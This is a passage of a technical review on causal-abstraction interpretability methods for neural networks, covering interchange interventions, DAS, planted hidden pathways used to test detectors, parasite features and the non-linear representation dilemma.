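| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Only the part that later weights read | 127.5 | 63.1 |

The preference is the difference between the model's scores for the two names, so a drop of more than 100 percent means the model now tends to prefer the wrong name. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect came from differences that don't affect the matrix's output. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and it lies where earlier work had found the signal.

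Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP layers that sit between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream. They also argue that patching one direction in an MLP's hidden units is roughly equivalent to a rank-one weight edit, so ROME could insert a fact by activating a dormant direction. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing hadn't located them.

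### Is it an illusion?

Several of the researchers who developed DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) first apply the splitting test to the toy network. They treat all three numbers as one vector, (h1, h2, g), with output weights (0, 2, 1). The direction (0, 0, 1) is clearly faithful, because it is g itself. It splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching with the second part alone raises the king's score from −1 to only −0.6, while patching with the whole direction raises it to 1. The second part alone therefore has 80 percent less effect, so the test would reject a faithful direction.

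This result depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling it to length 1 would make the loss even larger, but by the formula above, the rescaled patch raises the score to 1. The same happens with the illusory direction. When a network has only one output, the part of any direction that affects the output is a multiple of the output weights, and patching along those weights always copies the source's whole output. So the toy network is too small to show whether the test works.

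Wu and colleagues also make a more general argument that doesn't depend on this example. As inputs change, a layer's activations vary in many directions, and not all of these need to affect the next matrix's output. A direction that truly represents a variable will usually overlap with some that have no effect on that output. Wu and colleagues see this overlap as ordinary geometry, not a sign of error.

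They also suggest another way to read the toy network. We can write the king's activations, (−1, 0), as the sum of (−0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The first adds −1 to the score and the second adds 1. On this reading, the layer holds two copies of the gender whose effects cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that, in the toy case, the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on the choice of coordinates. But they find it implausible that MLP layers throughout a real model would contain pairs of copies that cancel perfectly.

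The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. Wu and colleagues see a patch that changes 4.2 percent of answers as a failure to find anything, especially compared with the roughly 85 percent that their rotations achieved on unfamiliar prompts in Alpaca. They add that the preference measure can mislead, because if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that models often have several parts contributing to one signal. If patching each of three parts removed half of the preference, patching all three together would change the answer.

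Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the experiments on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way only has to make the model return the source's answer, and it may not work for any other fact.

Researchers largely agree on where GPT-2 stores the order of the names. When Wu and colleagues trained their own directions, they got an IIA of 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP. Researchers still disagree about whether a patch that works through differences the network normally ignores reveals hidden structure or creates a variable that the network didn't have.

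### Harmless and harmful departures

Many edits produce unusual activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* treats these as harmless to many claims if the later computation ignores the difference from normal activations. For example, if later layers use only a variable's sign, changing the variable from 1 to 3 doesn't affect them, even if 3 never normally occurs alongside the other values in the layer.

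A departure can be harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a part of the network that stays inactive on ordinary inputs. The paper gives an example with four input values, a to d, and three units:

- u1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- u2 = max(0, b − 0.5)
- u3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network answers "A" if the three units add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. To turn B into A, we use an ordinary steering vector, the average A state minus the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

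| State | a, b, c, d | u1 | u2 | u3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed. The first works only through u3, which is 0 on every real input, while the second works through u1, which the network also uses for a real A. Someone who looked only at the answers couldn't tell them apart.

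A hidden pathway can also cause wrong answers in other contexts. The paper extends this network with a third answer, "C", and an extra number that represents the context. After the first edit, the network correctly answers A when the context number is below 0.75, but answers C when it is higher. Without the edit, it never answers C when the number is below 1. Tests that only use numbers below 0.75 would therefore miss the side effect, and nobody can test every context.

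Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim the edit is meant to support. The first edit is good evidence that the steering vector *can* produce the answer A, but poor evidence about how the network normally produces it.

One partial remedy is to add a term to DAS training that pulls each edited activation towards the average of real activations with the intended variable values. In the Alpaca price task, a small weight on this term brought edited activations closer to normal ones without lowering IIA. In small synthetic networks, a version of it also helped the learned directions transfer to new classes. But the term reduces both harmless and harmful departures from normal activations, and the paper offers no general way to tell them apart.

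### Planting pathways on purpose

To evaluate a detector of hidden pathways, we need to know which edits used one, and nobody knows this for an ordinary model. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore added hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose "he" or "she" after sentences like the one about the king, and "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet".

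A planted unit reads the input x of a later MLP layer along some direction u:

a = max(0, u · x − b)

The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · x on any of the test prompts, so the unit is 0 on all of them and doesn't change the model's answers. If an edit raises u · x above b, the unit becomes active and pushes the model towards one of the answers or, in some cases, an unrelated word.

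Liu and Chen then ran each of about 1.4 million edits twice, once with the planted units on and once with them off. If an edit produced the intended answer only with the units on, it succeeded by the wrong route. The edits included swaps of whole activation vectors, steering vectors and several forms of DAS.

They planted 24 units at a time, in four versions:

- **Silent:** new units push the output directly.
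- **Hijacked:** the units act through one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** the units act through 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** the units act through 128 existing neurons, none of which leaves its normal range, so only the combination of their values is unusual.

### Distance fails, clamping partly works

An obvious way to detect a wrong route is to measure the edited activation's distance from the nearest normal one. Liu and Chen evaluated this and other detectors by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong-route success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. On this measure, guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

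On the gender task, distance to the nearest normal activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-route successes tended to be closer to normal than the genuine ones. The distance never scored above 0.62 on either task. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can be enough to activate a planted unit, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger change.

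Their own detector looks at what happens after the edit:

1. For every later MLP neuron, record its normal range on prompts that lead to the same answer.
2. Rerun the edited model and force each neuron back into that range, one layer at a time.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears, and divide this by its typical preference on ordinary prompts.

In the four-value example, u3 is always 0 for a real A. Clamping it to 0 reduces the first edited sum from 0.5 to 0, so the network no longer answers A. The second edited state stays at 0.25 because all its units are already within their normal ranges.

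The table shows scores on the gender task. For the scores in the last column, an extra step before clamping moves each layer's activations to the closest combination that fits nearby normal ones.

| Model | Planted pathway | Distance | Clamping | Adjusting, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Silent | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2 | In-range | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Silent | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
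| Pythia-1.4B | In-range | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Silent | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | In-range | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Silent | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | In-range | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Clamping scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on the silent, hijacked and distributed versions, across all models and both tasks. In those versions single neurons leave their normal ranges, which is what clamping corrects, so the high scores are less impressive than they look. Clamping the silent units does nearly the same thing as switching them off, which is how Liu and Chen defined a wrong route.

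No one can yet reliably detect the in-range pathways, which are the real test of a detection method. The adjustment step raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 for the two Pythia models, and to 0.85 for Qwen on the verb task. On the gender task, the adjusted scores were little better than guessing for GPT-2 and no better than guessing for Qwen.

### What DAS does when a shortcut exists

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways. DAS training rewards only the right answer, so gradient descent will find a planted shortcut if it is easier to use than the model's own mechanism. On the gender task, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes depended mostly on the planted units in the silent, hijacked and distributed versions. On the verb task, the share was at most 7 percent for GPT-2 but reached 76 percent for Qwen.

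They then excluded the 32 directions along which activations varied most and the one that DAS had found in the original model, which together carried most of the real signal. On the gender task, DAS still succeeded on 8 to 26 percent of examples with these three kinds of pathway, and most of those successes came from the planted units. If success with DAS proved that a subspace was part of the normal mechanism, DAS should have failed here.

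A penalty for unusual activity in later layers helped in GPT-2, the only model it was tested on. With ordinary DAS on the gender task, the penalty cut the share of successes that depended on planted units from at least 98.5 percent to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. When the real signal was excluded, the penalty made DAS succeed less often, but at least 92 percent of the remaining successes still depended on the planted units.

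### How often models have hidden pathways of their own

These results show what can happen if a convenient hidden pathway exists, but they don't measure how common such pathways are. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to the original models and looked for successes in which clamping removed more than a typical preference. With whole-vector swaps, steering vectors and ordinary DAS, such cases made up at most 0.8 percent of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and there were none in Qwen.

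In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen tested a restricted form of DAS that excluded only the DAS direction and the single direction of greatest variation. It still found other directions that worked on 24 to 33 percent of examples, and none of its 2,232 successes failed the clamping test. The model's real signal probably extends over many directions, which would explain this result.

Qwen was the exception. With the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the gender task failed the test. All of these failures came from edits at the last token, where only 2 of 808 successes with ordinary DAS failed. The neurons involved were normally active, not dormant, and the edits had pushed them out of range.

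Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because clamping can overestimate an edit's dependence on unusual activity if later layers react to the clamping itself. They also have no planted units to switch off to check the result.

The low rates elsewhere have a similar limit. In the models with planted units, Liu and Chen found that the same threshold caught 80 to 94 percent of the wrong-route successes in which single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6 percent of the in-range cases. The original models could therefore contain many in-range pathways that this test would miss. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token.

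### Gender that controls a verb

An edit can mislead even if every later layer behaves normally. English verbs agree with their subjects in number but not in gender, so "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" both take "is". In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a deliberately absurd algorithm that uses "is" after a man and "are" after a woman. No competent model follows this rule, but they found alignment maps under which swapping the variable for the subject's gender changes the verb.

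In one thought experiment, a normal language model gets an extra neuron that records the subject's gender. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before. But swapping values along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number turns a difference in gender into a change in the verb's number.

The extra neuron is unnecessary in real models, which already have one direction that separates men from women and another that controls verbs. Sutter and colleagues call the combination a parasite feature. It links a direction that distinguishes the inputs to one that steers the output, although the model itself doesn't connect them.

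This problem is broader than the illusion Makelov and colleagues described. The model may use the gender direction for pronouns and the number direction for verbs, so neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant. The edited activation can even fall in a region where activations for plural subjects normally occur. Clamping might then reveal nothing wrong, because the later layers would process the activation as they do for any plural subject.

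### When a parasite must exist

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable alignment map exists whenever the activations meet a few conditions:

- Some direction cleanly separates the two groups of inputs.
- Some direction steers the output, so that a large enough push either way decides the answer.
- The two directions don't lie along the same line.
- Each group is compact enough along the separating direction. Swaps between groups must then move the activation far enough to change the answer, while swaps within a group must not.

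The proof builds a map that reads along one direction r and writes along another direction w:

h_new = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for gender and the second for the verb. The activation is (−1, −3) for a man and (1, −3) for a woman, and the model writes "are" only if the second number is positive. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 2), swapping in the woman's gender value moves the man's activation to (1, 1), so the model writes "are". Swapping between two men whose gender values differ by 0.2 changes the second number by only 0.4, so the verb stays singular.

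Ordinary DAS uses a rotation, which must read and write along the same direction, so it can't amplify the difference. In this example, the best rotation raises the second number by 1, to −2, and the verb stays singular. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, but it requires the two groups to be much further apart relative to how far the output direction needs to move.

The proof also assumes that the network and the algorithm agree when nobody intervenes. A model that adds correctly meets this condition for an algorithm with a carry, but the gender example doesn't, because the unedited model writes "is" after "the woman". The theorem explains how swaps can change the verb in that example, but the absurd rule is still not a full causal abstraction of the model.

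### A carry that can add seven

The gender rule is harmless because nobody would believe it. The carry in addition is more serious because many people would expect a model to have one. Llama 3.1 gets 99.1 percent of two-digit additions right. Mueller and colleagues included the carry as a variable in their interpretability benchmark, but they didn't find a good match for it using rotations.

Suppose the base problem is 27 + 64 = 91, which carries a 1, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't. Copying the carry from the source should change the base answer to 81. Sutter and colleagues got such swaps to work with a slightly more flexible map, which can stretch or mix the first two coordinates after the usual rotation. The swap then replaces one of those two coordinates.

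By the usual standard, this would be evidence that Llama has a carry variable. But the same kind of map could also make the supposed carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 percent accuracy each time. No sensible method of addition has a carry that adds 7. The map seems to take one direction that shows whether a problem has a carry and connect it to whichever direction produces the requested change.

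Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with a geometric test. The flexible part of the map has only two dimensions, so they could draw it as a plane. They moved prompts to points all over this plane and recorded how the model's answer changed. For a faithful feature, the direction that separates the inputs should also be the one that changes the output. This held for ordinary number agreement, where singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form.

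Problems with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, but moving prompts along that diagonal didn't change the answer. Only moving them along the perpendicular diagonal changed the answer by 10. The map for gender and verbs showed the same pattern.

Another check was to remove the two-dimensional plane from Llama's activations. This lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random planes left it at 99.12 percent on average. If Llama had depended on this plane for carrying, many more answers should have been wrong. Self-repair could have hidden some of the damage, though, so this check isn't conclusive.

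Another example suggests that these maps are easy to find. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to treat entertainment as positive and food as negative in sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". Swapping in the topic of a sentence about breakfast then made "negative" about 37 times as likely, relative to "positive", although both sentences expressed praise.

Most of the clear parasites came from maps that were slightly more flexible than rotations, so the results don't show that published DAS findings are usually wrong. But rotations are not always safe, since in GPT-2 Medium a rotation linked gender to verbs about as well as the more flexible map did. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether that rotation had found a parasite, though it is hard to see what else it could have found.

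The distinction between a parasite and a real feature is also informal. It depends on whether the two directions are causally unrelated in the model, and Sutter and colleagues give signs of this rather than a full definition. One sign is that the concepts are unrelated, as with gender and verb number. Another is that moving along the first direction doesn't affect where the second one changes the output. The carry clearly matters for addition, so only the second sign can count against it. Even if it does, Llama may have a genuine carry variable elsewhere, perhaps in a nonlinear form that neither kind of map can isolate.

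## An untrained language model that passes the test

The map that let Llama's supposed carry add seven was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In an earlier paper, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and three co-authors required only that the map be invertible. With such maps, even language models with random weights passed every swap test for an algorithm they had never learned.

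### Who gets the mango

The task is the same one GPT-2 solved in the Mary and John example. Here, Juana and Kristi find a mango at a bar, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm under test uses a single variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

Here the giver is Kristi, the second person. If we copy the variable from a sentence in which the first person is the giver, the answer should change from Juana to Kristi. The team tested this on four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many stages of training. The models had from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the team edited half of the coordinates in a middle layer.

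DAS would look for these coordinates with a rotation. The team instead used a reversible residual network, or RevNet, which can bend activation space as well as turn it. Each RevNet layer splits a vector into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = a + F(b) and b′ = b + G(a′)

F and G can be any functions, such as small neural networks. We can undo the layer by computing b = b′ − G(a′) and then a = a′ − F(b), even if F and G have no inverse.

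Suppose a and b are single numbers, F squares its input and G is zero. A base state of (1, 3) becomes (10, 3), and a source state of (2, 1) becomes (3, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (3, 3), which translates back to (−6, 3). Neither original state contained a negative number, so a map like this can send the network to states far from the original ones.

### Perfect scores with random weights

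RevNet maps reached an IIA of 100 percent on the untrained models. After training, they still worked well on the two larger models but less well on the two smaller ones, which never learned the task. The team suggests that late in training the small models' activations become too similar in direction for the map to separate them easily.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer RevNet had nearly perfect IIA before, at and after that point. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training went on, and a rotation came close to it only in the fully trained model. In five repeat runs with different random seeds, the eight-layer map usually worked, but it failed in one run where the model had learned the task, which the team attributes to poor training of the map.

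The test used new sentences, so these maps had not just memorised the training sentences, but the same names appeared in both. When the team tested with names that were not in the training data, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained model. For the trained model, the RevNet still had a perfect IIA and the rotation a fairly high one. This suggests that the map for the untrained model had learned to make that network output particular names, whereas the trained model represents the order in a way that doesn't depend on who the people are.

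Even the score of 100 percent doesn't make the algorithm an exact causal abstraction of the untrained model. If the base and source are the same sentence, translating the activation and then reversing the translation leaves it unchanged, whatever the map, so the model gives its ordinary answer, which is often wrong. The score doesn't cover these cases because it was measured on sampled pairs of different sentences.

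### Networks that compare pairs

The team also trained a small network on the pairs task. Under rotations, the network again matched the natural algorithm much less well in later layers, but under a ten-layer RevNet it matched nearly perfectly in every layer. Where the two comparisons appear to take place therefore depends on the kind of map we allow.

In random networks for this task, the most flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80 percent. The objects were random vectors, so the maps were tested on objects they had not seen in training. Overlap between training and test items therefore can't explain this result, though it might explain the one for the names. A random network can preserve enough information about its inputs for a powerful map to compute part of the comparison. Simpler maps did better as training progressed, as they had with Pythia.

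Even with the RevNet, the IIA for the algorithm that stores the first object stayed around 50 percent. The activations still contained the information, since 1.28 million different inputs all produced different activations. But in the third layer, the closest two states with the same answer were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.09 for states with different answers, so the map had to magnify tiny differences. It could do this for 1,000 training swaps, where IIA was above 99 percent, but not for 1.28 million.

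In another experiment, the team knew which algorithm each network used because they had trained it in with interchange interventions. The network sees three pairs of objects and should say yes if the second pair matches and at least one of the others does too. It could do this in two ways:

- Check whether pairs 1 and 2 both match and whether pairs 2 and 3 both match, then say yes if either check succeeds.
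- Check whether pair 2 matches and whether pair 1 or pair 3 matches, then say yes if both checks succeed.

After the team trained the first algorithm into a network's second layer, that algorithm had a perfect IIA in the layer under a rotation, while the second had only about 0.75. After they trained in the second algorithm, the first scored about 0.65. The flexible map almost erased these differences, so its scores no longer showed which algorithm the team had trained in.

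### Why a perfect map exists

The theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* explains part of this. It applies to any algorithm that solves a task and any network that meets five conditions:

- **Inputs:** we could put all possible inputs in a list, even an endless one. This holds for texts and for digital images.
- **No lost information:** different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
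- **Reachable answers:** in every layer, some activation pattern leads to each possible answer, without a tie.
- **Enough room:** the network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
- **Correct answers:** the network already solves the task.

When these conditions hold, there is an invertible map under which every interchange intervention gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The untrained Pythia models don't meet the last condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee their perfect scores, which were found by experiment.

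The proof assigns a number to every input. Suppose input 7 in the pairs task is (0, 1, 0, 1), where neither pair matches, and input 12 is (1, 1, 0, 0), where both do. The map translates the activations on input 7 into the code (7, 7) and those on input 12 into (12, 12). Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can use it to look up the value of any variable in any algorithm.

Now we copy the first coordinate, which stands for "the first pair matches", from input 12 to input 7. In the new code, (12, 7), the first comparison comes from input 12 and everything else from input 7, so the algorithm answers "different relations". Because no ordinary input has this code, we can define the map to send it to any unused activation pattern that makes the network answer "different relations".

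We do the same for every other mixed code. A small enough change to a pattern leaves the answer the same, so each answer has a continuous region of patterns. We never run out of patterns, because such a region contains more of them than any list can, and the mixed codes can all be put in a list. We then repeat the construction layer by layer.

Codes such as (7, 7) don't allow this freedom because they have to translate back into the network's real activations. The network must therefore already give correct answers without an edit.

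The map succeeds because we used the algorithm to build it. The network only had to have different activations for different inputs and be able to produce each answer. The team calls this an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of swaps, or that it would work on new inputs.

The paper's title refers to the choice of which maps to allow. If we allow every invertible map, we learn almost nothing about the network from a perfect match, but if we allow only rotations, we may miss variables that the network stores in another form. Researchers had a similar argument about probes, because a complex probe may learn the task itself instead of detecting what the network encodes. They proposed ways to limit or measure a probe's complexity but never settled on one.

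### Rocks and walls

Philosophers faced a version of this problem decades earlier. *Computation in Context* (2024) describes a simple account of computation, in which a physical system runs a program if we can map its states to the program's states so that the transitions match. Suppose a rock warms up and passes through the states r1, r2 and r3, and a program switches from 0 to 1 and back to 0. If we map r1 and r3 to 0 and r2 to 1, the rock runs the program on this account.

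Hilary Putnam used this kind of argument in 1988 to show that the simple account implies almost everything is a computer. John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it had the right structure. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle argued against the idea that the mind relates to the brain as a program relates to hardware.

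*Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* describes how defenders of computational theories of mind have generally accepted that unrestricted maps are a problem and have tried to restrict them. Scheutz (1998) discusses a proposal to allow only "standard" interpretations of the terms that describe a computer. David Chalmers required the system to have a separate part for each part of the computation, with matching causal relations between them. The rock fails this test because its map covers only what happened, not what would have happened from a different starting state.

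Interchange interventions test exactly these what-if relations, yet the theorem guarantees that a suitable map will pass the tests. Adding causal requirements therefore isn't enough to prevent triviality if the map can be anything. Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to Putnam and Searle in their paper on computational explanation, and for this reason call it an even stronger triviality argument.

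The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* uses computational complexity to respond to the older arguments. A related objection to the theorem's maps has some merit. Building such a map requires working out the algorithm's answer for every mixed code, so most of the computation is in the map.

### Predicting what the network will do next

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion. If a map lets us set the variable "the first pair matches" and always get the predicted result, it gives us the control that a causal explanation is supposed to give. They are willing to call this implementation, and they read the proof as a method for building the right edits. But they deny that every true statement about implementation is a good explanation.

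We usually want to know what a system will do on inputs we haven't tried, or after more training. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that the child checks each pair and then compares the results. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, this explanation predicts that the child can compare pairs of arrows too, whereas a map built from a list of shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this.

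Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this idea on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. They wanted to predict whether a model would answer correctly, and they tried two methods:

- **Counterfactual simulation** checks whether the model has formed the key causal variables on the input in question.
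- **Value probing** reads the values of those variables and predicts from them whether the answer will be right.

Both methods predicted correctness well on familiar kinds of input. The task could also change, for example by giving the amounts in Alpaca's price-limits task in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. On changed tasks, both did better than methods that use features without checking their causal role. Geiger and colleagues note that the two methods used only linear maps to find the variables.

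This supports the idea that located variables can be part of how a model normally works, since a map that had only memorised its training inputs would be little help after such a change. The test with new names also supports it, as do the transfer tests, which boundless DAS failed when it was applied to an untrained copy of Alpaca's architecture. But good predictions don't rule out every false explanation. The parasite that links gender to verbs should also work for new nouns, because the model separates men from women and singular from plural for those nouns as well.

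How far we change the inputs also matters. The map for untrained Pythia still worked on new sentences but failed on new names. When the objects were random vectors, IIA in random networks was above 80 percent even on unseen test items. Asking whether a map generalises is therefore useful only if we say what it should generalise to, and we should be able to tell from the algorithm which changes make no difference.

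### When linear maps are enough

Many researchers avoid the theorem by allowing only linear maps. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store variables along directions or in flat subspaces. Geiger and colleagues list successes of linear methods in arithmetic, factual recall, game playing, sentiment and grammar. In the Pythia experiment, the rotation's IIA followed the model's own accuracy much more closely than the RevNet's did. Sutter's team takes this as intuitive support for linear maps but can't justify it formally. But the rotation sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

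Linear maps can mislead too, as the parasites in GPT-2 Medium showed, and some networks do store variables nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks stored each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude, and researchers call this arrangement an onion.

Suppose the three positions have sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A is stored as 1.01 along the A direction and 0.1 along the B direction. Changing the first A to B should give 0.01 along A and 1.1 along B. Swapping the value along the A direction would replace both A's at once, and no subspace holds just the first symbol.

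Other apparent exceptions are less of a problem. Language models can represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Moving three days ahead then means turning about 154 degrees around the circle, and no single steering vector can do that for every day. But the circle lies in a plane, and a rotation of the activation space can isolate that plane, so we can copy the day from one input to another. *Arithmetic in the Wild* describes how the angle can carry the variable.

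Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a nonlinear map. That is a good reason to try linear maps first, though researchers have looked for linear variables far more often than for nonlinear ones. In their later paper on parasites, Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence of more complex representations. They recommend trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers check the results for parasites.

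We also can't assume that training always produces linear representations. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives how they develop in simple networks. With one smooth activation function, the result can be close to that of a fully linear network, but with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, it can be very different.

### More than one right answer

Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a single explanation. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match several parts of it. Some of these matches are compatible, like "both pairs" and "the first pair" in the pairs task. Others describe different ways of reaching the answer, and we need further evidence to choose between them.

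Two descriptions may also differ only in their coordinates. For example, two separately trained models may each store a concept in a block of features but arrange the information inside the block differently. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove which changes of coordinates preserve every constructive abstraction built on such blocks. We can recode each block with any invertible function, including a nonlinear one, and move its coordinates to other positions, as long as we keep track of which ones belong to which concept. Any other invertible change breaks at least one abstraction.

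For example, let X1 and X2 be binary variables in separate blocks. We replace X1 with Y1, which is 1 when X1 and X2 differ, and keep X2 as Y2. To set X1 to 0 in the new coordinates, we must copy Y2 into Y1, so the edit no longer sets a variable to a constant. Reading X1 also requires both new variables. The circuit M* in the pairs task caused the same problem.

Some changes that mix blocks are still harmless for a particular abstraction. If a concept depends only on whether two features differ, flipping both leaves the concept unchanged, even if a feature from another block determines when they flip. In a small experiment with synthetic data, Zaghw and colleagues transferred edits between separately trained models, and the edits had approximately the same effects.

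Zaghw and colleagues' result shows that nonlinearity alone doesn't make causal abstraction trivial. The maps in Sutter's proof are trivial because they put information about the whole input into every coordinate. But Zaghw and colleagues' theorem starts with known blocks, so we can't use it to choose them.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid naming an algorithm at all. They test whether two networks share one:

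1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task.
2. Check whether a network's activations are at least as similar to its own variant's as to the other network's.
3. Repeat this n times in both directions, and let s be the number of times the answer is yes.

The score is

1 − |s/n − 1|

If the networks share an algorithm, a variant should be closer only about half the time, so s is about n and the score is close to 1. If the variants are always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0.

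Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-coded six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 versions of each. Pairs with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01.

They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of naming who receives something. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for it. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one.

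The score measures how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into the other's. Two networks that use the same algorithm could therefore get a low score if one stores its variables nonlinearly.
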